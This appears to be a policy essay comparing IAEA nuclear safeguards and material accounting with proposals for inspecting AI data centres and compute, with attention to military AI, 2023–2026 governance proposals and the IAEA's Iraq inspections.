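The NPT widened inspection in 1970, and the states without nuclear weapons expected something in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also gain some confidence that their neighbours are not building bombs, which may be worth more to many of them than the technology.

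The nuclear powers gave up much less, since Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Goldschmidt writes of the treaty's "fundamental discriminatory aspects" and traces them to the 1947 peace treaties, which barred Italy, Romania and other defeated countries from having atomic weapons.

The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be much more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear history supports this, since the plan for a monopoly failed in 1946, while the IAEA began as a modest agency and grew into a large inspectorate. But the partial measures came late and left out the countries that already had the bomb. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, two years after the IAEA opened. The NPT bargain constrained the leading military powers least,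 and many of the worst fears about military AI concern those powers.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

The phrase "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. This body would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute (the processing done by AI chips). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models. The proposal did not discuss armed forces. Its threshold could in principle apply to a military laboratory, but only if a government agreed to let the inspectors in.

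The following month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He called separately for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and has kept the two subjects apart ever since.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model that August in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify whether each country regulates AI properly, so it would not need to inspect every company itself. Certified countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell them AI chips. This would allow the organisation to put pressure on countries without a Security Council vote. The proposal does not cover military AI.

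An advisory body that Guterres had appointed made more modest proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, an exchange on standards and a fund to help poorer countries. It did not recommend an agency with inspectors, although it left the option open in case the risks became more serious. None of its proposals would have given anyone access to military systems.

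The draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 is much closer to the Baruch Plan. MIRI is an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its treaty would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model and put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. Such a cap has to apply to armies as well as companies, because an exempt military laboratory could build the system that the treaty is meant to prevent. But the cap would not affect most of today's military AI, since a program that recognises tanks from a drone, for example, needs very little compute by comparison.

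### The proposals of 2026

The nuclear comparison came up again during the race to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. On 16 September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of her interview with AFP, she said that the world was close to a third world war and that AI would add to the danger from nuclear weapons. She said humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and to ensure AI is regulated.

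A-Baki clearly had military AI in mind, unlike most people who have proposed nuclear-style rules. But in the interview she did not describe an agency, an inspection or a specific rule. She said that the United States and China had to reach an agreement and that their presidents should cooperate. She admitted that the Security Council was paralysed but did not commit to changing its five veto-holding members. No system regulates those five countries' nuclear weapons the way the IAEA inspects civilian plants elsewhere, so "like nuclear weapons" could mean a strict regime or almost none.

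Another candidate, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, had proposed a special body on AI a day earlier. It would oversee the UN's own AI work and might create frameworks for safety and governance, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. He warned that drones and AI might come to dominate humanity, but he did not say that the body would deal with armed forces.

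Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, rejected the model at a candidates' debate on 23 July. He said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He wanted a collaborative platform where participants would define rules of behaviour together and keep a human in the loop. Two weeks earlier, he had given RIA Novosti a less specific objection, doubting that anyone could take in all of AI at once.

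Guterres, meanwhile, had moved from the idea of an agency to a shared framework. At the General Assembly on 22 September, he compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and control escalation. Moyo (2026) reports in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* that Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks and cooperate on testing. The comparison is more to the hotlines and arms control talks that the superpowers ran between themselves than to the IAEA.

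On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN secretary-general called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the close of the summit he asked only that states begin discussions, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, a news agency report.

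The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Developers or governments would also report serious incidents across borders. But Guterres wants compatible national systems rather than a single global model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The summit did not try to produce a treaty or binding rules. An overseer in such a system might evaluate models that companies submit, but it would have no right to enter a data centre, let alone a military one.

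Berliner Zeitung also cites a preview report saying that the summit left out military AI. Guterres nevertheless repeated his call there for a ban on autonomous weapons. In July he had described AI in military settings as his biggest concern, according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). His most detailed plan for independent oversight therefore does not cover military AI.

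### Why so many designs leave military AI out

The simplest reason to leave military AI off the agenda is that the major powers would probably stay away otherwise. Governments already test cars, medicines and aircraft for safety, so civilian AI rules extend a familiar practice, but governments do not let outsiders test their missiles. Even with military AI excluded, it is uncertain whether the United States and China would take part. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to the Bridgetown call.

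The nuclear precedent supports the same conclusion. A body modeled closely on the IAEA would inspect civilian activity. But armies can copy civilian AI models and easily put civilian chips to military use. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) describes AI chips designed for civilian use moving to the battlefield.

Leaving armies out is still defensible as a first step. Many military systems are built on commercial models, so a company that must test its model before release may remove some faults before an army uses it. But an army can ask the company for a special version after the tests, or train the model further on secret data. A civilian certificate would then be weak evidence of how the military version behaves.

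### What would states receive for accepting inspection?

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in exchange for technology that few countries could supply. The closest equivalent in the UN's AI plans is a global fund for AI skills, data and computing power, for which Guterres is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges. The Bridgetown declaration named no donors. The fund is needed, at least for safety work. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures from a UN official in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

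A fund might persuade a small country to adopt common tests, but it is not clear that it would persuade one to open its military systems, because AI is much easier to get than a reactor was in 1957. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major commercial technology used around the world, with lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology had. A defence ministry can download a capable model today without promising anything. The offer of access would have to include something still scarce, such as large amounts of compute or the newest models.

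Buyers also have some leverage. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that developers should accept AI security principles as a condition for access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the purchase terms for AI products to include the right to switch them off. These ideas could work on companies that sell to many countries, but an army that builds a system for its own use doesn't depend on access to markets.

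Suppliers could also withhold the technology, as Trager and colleagues suggest for chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the countries where they are based have more control over chips than anyone has over software. But the early nuclear age shows the risk of relying on this for long. The United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and Groves was confident that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb with the uranium it had, but it tested one in 1949.

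Denying countries a technology can also push them, including allies, to produce it themselves. In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended Britain's wartime nuclear cooperation with the United States. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make nuclear weapons itself. A ban on chip sales might similarly allow some years for negotiation, while giving the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own chips.

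These inducements mean little to the United States or China, which already have the technology. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Inspection could benefit either leading country only by limiting the other, and each would want that only if it valued the limit more than its own freedom to advance. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

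Zaidi and Dafoe argue that such a trade may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because there is no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. More warheads, by contrast, add little to a country's security once it can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack. But this argument applies to a race for capability in general. If each side promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, both would benefit from a lower risk of accidental war, regardless of which had the better models. The political bargain therefore looks more promising for a narrow rule about nuclear command than for a general limit on military AI.

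Another difference is that governments owned and paid for nearly all early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. States would need national laws to bind those companies to an agreement. This obstacle may be smaller than it seems, since safeguards already reach private nuclear operators through national laws. Companies can also lobby for exemptions, and there is a precedent from 1946, when Baruch may have returned mining and refining to private hands partly to protect the industry's independence.

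### Is the IAEA the wrong model?

Ian Stewart, a specialist in non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA may not be the best model for regulating AI. Grossi's remark about diffuse development summarises a common argument for this view. Nuclear material is rare and physical, and relatively few plants can make it usable in a bomb, whereas software is easy to copy and thousands of organisations develop it.

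Defenders of the IAEA model can reply that development is diffuse only for small and medium-sized AI systems. Training one of the most powerful systems takes an enormous number of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An agency could watch those few sites and ignore nearly all AI developers, which is why OpenAI and MIRI both based their proposals on thresholds. Whether inspectors could learn enough at such a site is a technical question that requires comparing these sites with nuclear plants.

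This is a reasonable answer if the danger comes from the most powerful models. It works much less well for military AI, where a modest program can do great harm. A missile-warning system or drone-targeting program trained on a few ordinary servers could mislead its operators. An agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss both. Grossi's objection is therefore stronger against an IAEA for military AI than against one for superintelligence.

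*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. It argues that AI agreements should be designed to make giving up sovereignty easier. It also points to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces through direct negotiation, without handing authority to an international agency. For the two leading military AI powers, SALT may be a more useful precedent than the IAEA, although a similar agreement would give every other country even less of a say.

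Zaidi and Dafoe are less pessimistic about ambitious plans than the outcome in 1946 might suggest. They stress that international ownership of atomic energy became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from some people who cared mainly about national power. The shock of the bombing had made a radical idea respectable. They also caution that this is a single case, and that a new technology may not produce such a visible disaster before governments have to decide. An AI failure in a war might be hard to identify, because the army involved could blame an operator or keep the cause secret.

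Grossi's collaborative platform avoids most of these difficulties because it requires much less. AbdulRasheed Hussain, a Nigerian policy analyst interviewed by Legit.ng, supports such platforms but warns that the most powerful actors may ignore voluntary rules. That is close to the present situation in military AI. A platform could still help countries agree on a definition of human control, which inspectors would need before they could check for it.

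## What inspectors count at a nuclear plant and what they could count in a data centre

Nuclear inspectors largely do accounting, comparing the material a plant should contain with what they find there. They rely on seals, cameras and laboratory tests where the accounts are not precise enough. Researchers have proposed that inspectors keep similar accounts of the operations that AI chips perform. Inspectors could probably use these one day to detect the training of a very large model, but they would miss most military AI, which needs far less computing.

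### From declaration to conclusion

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. Under a rule the IAEA's Board approved in 1992, the state should send the first design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Inspectors use this information to divide the plant into areas and choose where to measure material as it enters and leaves.

The operator keeps a ledger for each area and takes stock from time to time. Inspectors then check a sum that the IAEA calls the material balance equation:

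Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If the operator finds only 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Where operators handle whole items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Plants that process powders or liquids nearly always show a difference, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

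Inspectors don't take the ledger on trust. They measure a random sample of the containers, and the IAEA has a simple formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the number a cheat would have to empty to get a given amount of material, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing all the emptied containers. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must measure 88 cans.

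A more careful cheat could instead take 40 g from every can, only 2% of the contents. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector outside the can will reveal an empty can or a dummy, but it may miss a 2% loss. Inspectors therefore send some small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria for more exact analysis. They limit the number of these analyses and use quicker methods for the rest.

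Seals and cameras help keep inspectors' measurements valid between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection, and some electronic seals record the time of each opening. If the seals are intact and the cameras show no movement, inspectors do not need to measure everything again. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so when inspectors find a broken seal, they measure the contents to check whether any material is missing.

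The Agency takes environmental samples to look for activities that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with very clean cotton, and a laboratory examines individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of uranium isotopes in one particle can show that somebody enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if the material left the building long ago.

The Agency then weighs this alongside its other information about the country. It can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities only if it finds no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

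### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material to look for, so the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which they cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

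*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often assume it is. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its members would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the IAEA's choice of figure is partly a decision about budgets.

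The Agency also has a timeliness goal, the time within which it aims to detect a diversion. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The table combines the IAEA's estimates of that time with the detection goals given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
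|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

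The one-month detection goal for separated plutonium is longer than a well-prepared state would need to make the bomb's parts. The state would still have to assemble the bomb, but inspectors could meet their goal and still give other governments almost no warning. The IAEA can also extend its detection goals for a state where it has concluded there are no undeclared activities.

### A plant too large to measure exactly

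The IAEA's goals are hardest to meet at large plants that process plutonium in bulk. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation of the annual balance is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts could easily be off by that much even if no plutonium had been diverted.

Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years when no material is missing, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But someone who removes 132 kg has an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement errors are as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. Inspectors can be 95% sure of an alarm only if the true loss is another 132 kg above the threshold. The smallest loss they can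 reliably detect is therefore about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the IAEA's accounting, cites a similar real case. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho reprocessing plant would be 246 kg a year.

Lyman suggests tolerating more false alarms, as airports do. But even if inspectors accepted a false alarm in one out of every five years when no material was diverted, the detectable loss in the example would fall only to about 199 kg, which is still 25 significant quantities. The IAEA is understandably more cautious, because an alarm at a nuclear plant may amount to accusing a government of making a bomb. It gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, which would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

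Taking inventory more often would help more. If the plant did so every month with the same 1% uncertainty, the smallest loss it could detect would be about 22 kg a month. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and someone could avoid detection by taking less than that each month. Operators are also reluctant to empty their equipment for a full inventory, which in 2005 was normally done once a year.

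Large discrepancies have occurred. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator resisted when the IAEA asked it to cut the equipment open, and agreed only after a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 it had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. For years nobody could rule out theft by measurement, though Lyman does not claim that any took place.

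Imprecise accounts are still useful. In 2005 a pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody suspected a leak for eight months, until the plant's safeguards accountants saw a discrepancy in their figures. Several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were not working.

Inspectors have to rely on seals and cameras to make up for what the accounts miss. Someone who steals 8 kg of plutonium must carry it out of the building, and a camera or radiation detector at the exit works equally well whether the plant handles 80 kg a year or 8,000 kg. Seals on finished containers also reduce the amount of material that inspectors must measure again. But the protection these devices add is hard to measure, because it depends on whether inspectors have thought of every way out. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's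 *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) argues that the Agency still cannot be confident of detecting the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

To match the original, an "IAEA for AI" would therefore need accounts that are good enough to narrow the search, though not perfect, and other evidence to cover the rest.

### Counting operations instead of kilograms

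Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes so much arithmetic that inspectors could in principle account for it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan for doing so, using the IAEA as a precedent, and later researchers have built on it.

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run of at least 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The smallest run covered would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 29 days with 100,000 chips, or in about nine and a half months with 10,000. Either number of chips would need a site large enough for inspectors to look for.

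Inspectors could then draw up a balance for each data centre by estimating how many operations its chips performed in a year, perhaps from their electricity use, and subtracting the operations the owner declared. At the rate above, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If inspectors knew this total to within 1% and used the same alarm rules as at the plutonium plant, they could reliably detect a gap of about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half of one training run. With a 1% error at the plutonium plant, 33 significant quantities could go missing undetected.

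By this calculation, accounting works better for giant training runs than for plutonium, because one forbidden run uses a large share of a data centre's annual capacity. But the 1% error comes from the nuclear example, and there is no good reason to expect power meters to be that accurate. With a 5% error, two whole runs could go undetected.

It is also hard to tell how much useful computing the chips do. They spend part of their time waiting for data, and developers commonly get about half of the theoretical maximum from them during training, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mainly at the research institute RAND. If an owner claims to get 40% but actually gets 50%, the owner has a quarter more computing than the inspectors believe, which in this data centre is enough for three undeclared runs a year. Baker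 and colleagues propose that inspectors assume an efficient rate from the start and help honest owners to reach it, but they list the estimates this would require among the unsolved problems.

Most military AI falls outside such accounts. If a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage takes a millionth as much computing as the run in the example, one chip can train it in about three days. Finished models are even easier to miss. A server with eight of these chips would need about 1,000 years to carry out the 10^26-operation run, but an army could use a few such servers in an ordinary office to run a finished model that sorts intercepted messages or suggests targets.

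Shavit notes that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on consumer hardware, and that small models could guide terrorists' drones. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. They list limits on military models among the rules states might want to verify, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Inspectors can learn from counting chips that a country has trained, or could train, a very powerful model, but not whether an army is using one.

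### How inspectors might check the accounts

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's own framework. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work is genuine and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if the state can secretly build another.

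A registry of chips would be the main defence against hidden sites. Chipmakers' home countries could record each chip at the factory and track it through every sale. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check that the registered chips are there. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, as Shavit points out, and governments may be unable to find many of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add sting operations against people who trade in unregistered hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, cites research on other clues, including ways to confirm where chips are and the cooling systems of data centres.

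Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. For each copy, the chip's owner would give inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file would change the hash, but the hash reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips.

The IAEA's sampling formula can estimate how many chips inspectors would need to examine to detect a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them took part in the run. If each of those 1,000 kept a reliable record, inspectors would need to examine only about 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that took part. If the run used a single server with eight chips, they would need to examine about 25,000.

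The method also depends on chips that the owner can't alter. Some of the necessary security features are already common because companies want protection against hackers. A government that controls the building and has years to work on the chips is a much stronger opponent than a hacker, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that current chips probably could not withstand such a government. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to develop thoroughly checked designs and persuade the leading chipmakers to adopt them.

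A saved copy of the weights means little by itself, so inspectors would also check the training logs. The developer would keep a log of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick a few segments of the run and repeat the training. If the result matches the next saved version of the model, the log is probably genuine. Inspectors could also check whether the data included material that the agreement forbids.

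Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round off their results, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different answer. Baker and colleagues think this problem can be solved for running a finished model, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. They are less confident about catching a developer who designs false training data to pass the test. The two sides would also need somewhere to repeat the work. The proposed solution is a small computing cluster, which has yet to be built. Both sides would guard it, to assure the developer that nobody is stealing the model and the inspectors that nobody is faking the result.

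*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on the chips. Inspectors would put equipment on the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world, and record a hash and a time for everything that passes through. Later they could ask the owner to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The equipment resembles the detectors at the exits of a plutonium plant and has a similar weakness, because inspectors must be sure they have found every exit.

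Physical inspection is the method closest to the IAEA's own work and the closest to being ready. Inspectors can count racks of chips, read electricity meters, and look for hidden power cables or unmetered generators. A few standard meters can measure how much electricity a whole building uses, but measuring each chip separately might require changes to the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The strictest form would combine short-notice visits with constant monitoring, and inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for hidden features. The same paper quotes Miles Brundage and colleagues, who think that neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for this form.

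Finally, inspectors could question the people who do the work. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and data centres also need builders, suppliers and cooling technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. There, staff could compare parts of the official declaration with what they know. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody outside could tell who had reported something. Whistleblowers already help regulators in finance, where they contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023.

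Whistleblower schemes need little new technology and are one of the few methods that could in theory expose a small military system, but in practice they would be least effective against such systems. A secret project may employ a few dozen carefully chosen people, who could go to prison for talking, and a defence ministry is unlikely to send them to meet foreign inspectors.

All of this is far less developed than nuclear safeguards, which inspectors have practised for more than 60 years. Baker and colleagues believe that six kinds of check could eventually back each other up: chip features, taps on the cables between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But they expect that a determined state could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Governments that wanted an agreement today would have to rely mainly on site visits,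 whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

### How far the comparison goes

Few plants can make nuclear material or AI chips, but the scarcity of nuclear material has been much more durable. The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have stayed the same since at least 1980, because the physics of a bomb does not change. A limit on computing would go out of date as chips became faster and developers learned to train equally good models with fewer operations. Inspectors could raise the limit over time to keep up with the leading developers, but that would not help much with military AI, since an army may be satisfied with a model that was the best in the world two years ago.

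Uranium is also much easier to detect than computing. It leaves particles on walls and clothes, and inspectors can analyse their isotopes to learn what someone did with it. A training run leaves no such trace in the building once it ends, and Shavit notes that beneficial and criminal projects use the same hardware while they run. In principle, though, a complete training log could show inspectors exactly what went into a model and when, which is more than they can learn from a swipe sample indicating that somebody enriched uranium. But unlike uranium particles, which settle on surfaces whether or not the owner wants them to, the log exists only if the owner keeps it.

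The most serious difference is that a model can be copied, which leaves nothing missing for an inspector to find. Shavit proposes checking the training instead, since nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet. This could work for future models, but it is too late for those that people can already download. Baker and colleagues also mention encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can run them. To use such a model, an army would have to accept foreign-approved chips in its own systems, and it would probably prefer to train another model.

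Hashes let inspectors compare files in a data centre without reading them, though nuclear inspectors have protected secrets with simpler methods that could also be used there. Those inspectors can read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner can open a random sample of the instruments to check for hidden functions. But hashes don't show what a model does, and tests that could show this would bring back the risk of exposing its weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors have worked on information barriers, which confirm one agreed fact about a secret object, but agreeing on that fact is much harder for a targeting model than for a lump of plutonium.

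Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but safeguards are still possible. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and governments have agreed on numbers that separate ordinary fuel from material for weapons. No such number exists for a model that finds lorries in satellite images, which may serve a traffic department and an artillery unit on the same day. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement might restrict the use of weapons data in training, and inspectors could check the training logs for it. An army could still train a model on such data after the inspection, using only a few chips.

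Inspectors might be better able to check a rule about one particular system. Suppose a state agreed to show them a missile-warning program and to use only that version. They could record its hash and compare it with the installed copy's hash on each visit, much as they check a seal. This would cost little and would not require counting chips. A match would show that the state had not changed the program, but not whether its officers also consulted another one. Nor would it show whether a person must approve a launch, which depends on procedures as well as software.

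## Four times the IAEA dealt with weapons or military material

IAEA safeguards cover peaceful nuclear material, but the Agency has sometimes dealt with weapons or military material. It uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, checked what was left of South Africa's arsenal, and helped the United States and Russia design a way to verify plutonium from their warheads. It has also been negotiating with Australia and Brazil over uranium for submarines. The Agency needed special permission or a special arrangement each time, so these cases are the best available guide to how it might take on a task in military AI.

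### Iraq after 1991

Before 1991, Iraq was an NPT member in apparently good standing. IAEA inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but these took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq carried out much of its secret work in the other buildings. Governments at the time thought the Agency's job was to check what states declared, and inspectors had no authority to inspect those buildings.

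That changed when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state without that state's consent. Iraq had to hand over its weapons-usable nuclear material to the IAEA, let inspectors into any site the UN chose, and accept the destruction of anything connected with nuclear weapons. The Council gave the IAEA only the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and also supported the nuclear inspectors.

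The Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team of a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. It sent its first mission, with 35 members, in May. The inspectors soon found most of the declared fuel, some of which the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. But the Iraqis had stripped the suspicious buildings and scattered debris around them to hide what the buildings were for. At another site, Tarmiya, inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

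The explanation was electromagnetic enrichment, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. A machine called a calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so that operators can collect it separately. The method uses a lot of power and very large magnets. Veterans of the American wartime programme studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, while new reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left.

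The second mission searched for the discs. Guards turned the inspectors away from a military camp, and by the time the inspectors got in three days later, the equipment had gone. They then arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September another team seized weapon-design documents from offices in Baghdad, and the authorities held the team in a car park for several days.

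The Agency could not have done this alone. Kelley (2023), an American weapon engineer, took part in the inspections as a deputy leader of the Action Team. He writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA had no centrifuge specialists on its staff and little knowledge of weapons, so it borrowed experts from a few governments. Almost all the American experts belonged to the US intelligence community, and Americans made up about 90% of the teams that raided the Baghdad offices. An inspectorate for military AI would probably have a similar problem. The people best able to judge a targeting system work for armed forces and their contractors, and the inspected state would have good reason to suspect them of spying.

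The part of the Iraqi case closest to AI came later. From 1994 the Action Team had a permanent base in Baghdad, and by 1998 it had carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews. Most of its inspections in those years were at non-nuclear sites such as machine-tool factories and chemical plants. Inspectors kept a database of machine tools across the country and regularly checked their serial numbers to make sure nobody was using them for weapons. A Security Council mandate can therefore extend the Agency's inspections well beyond nuclear material. By the same reasoning, inspectors could have examined computers that Iraq might have used to simulate a bomb. But everything they checked had to have some possible connection with nuclear weapons.

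The team was not well prepared for digital evidence. Some of the seized files were on old eight-inch floppy disks that it could not read, so it paid the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors to download and translate them. According to Kelley, the files contained only dull administrative material, but an AI inspectorate could hardly rely on the government it was inspecting to open files for it.

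The mandate was strong on paper but had practical limits. The Council expected the Agency to plan the destruction of Iraq's programme in 45 days and carry it out in another 45, but the work took until early 1994. Inspectors feared they would run out of time, so they destroyed some equipment before anyone had studied it properly, including centrifuge parts that would have shown how Iraqi designs had evolved. Contamination at the Agency also caused false results in a few environmental samples, which led to unjustified accusations.

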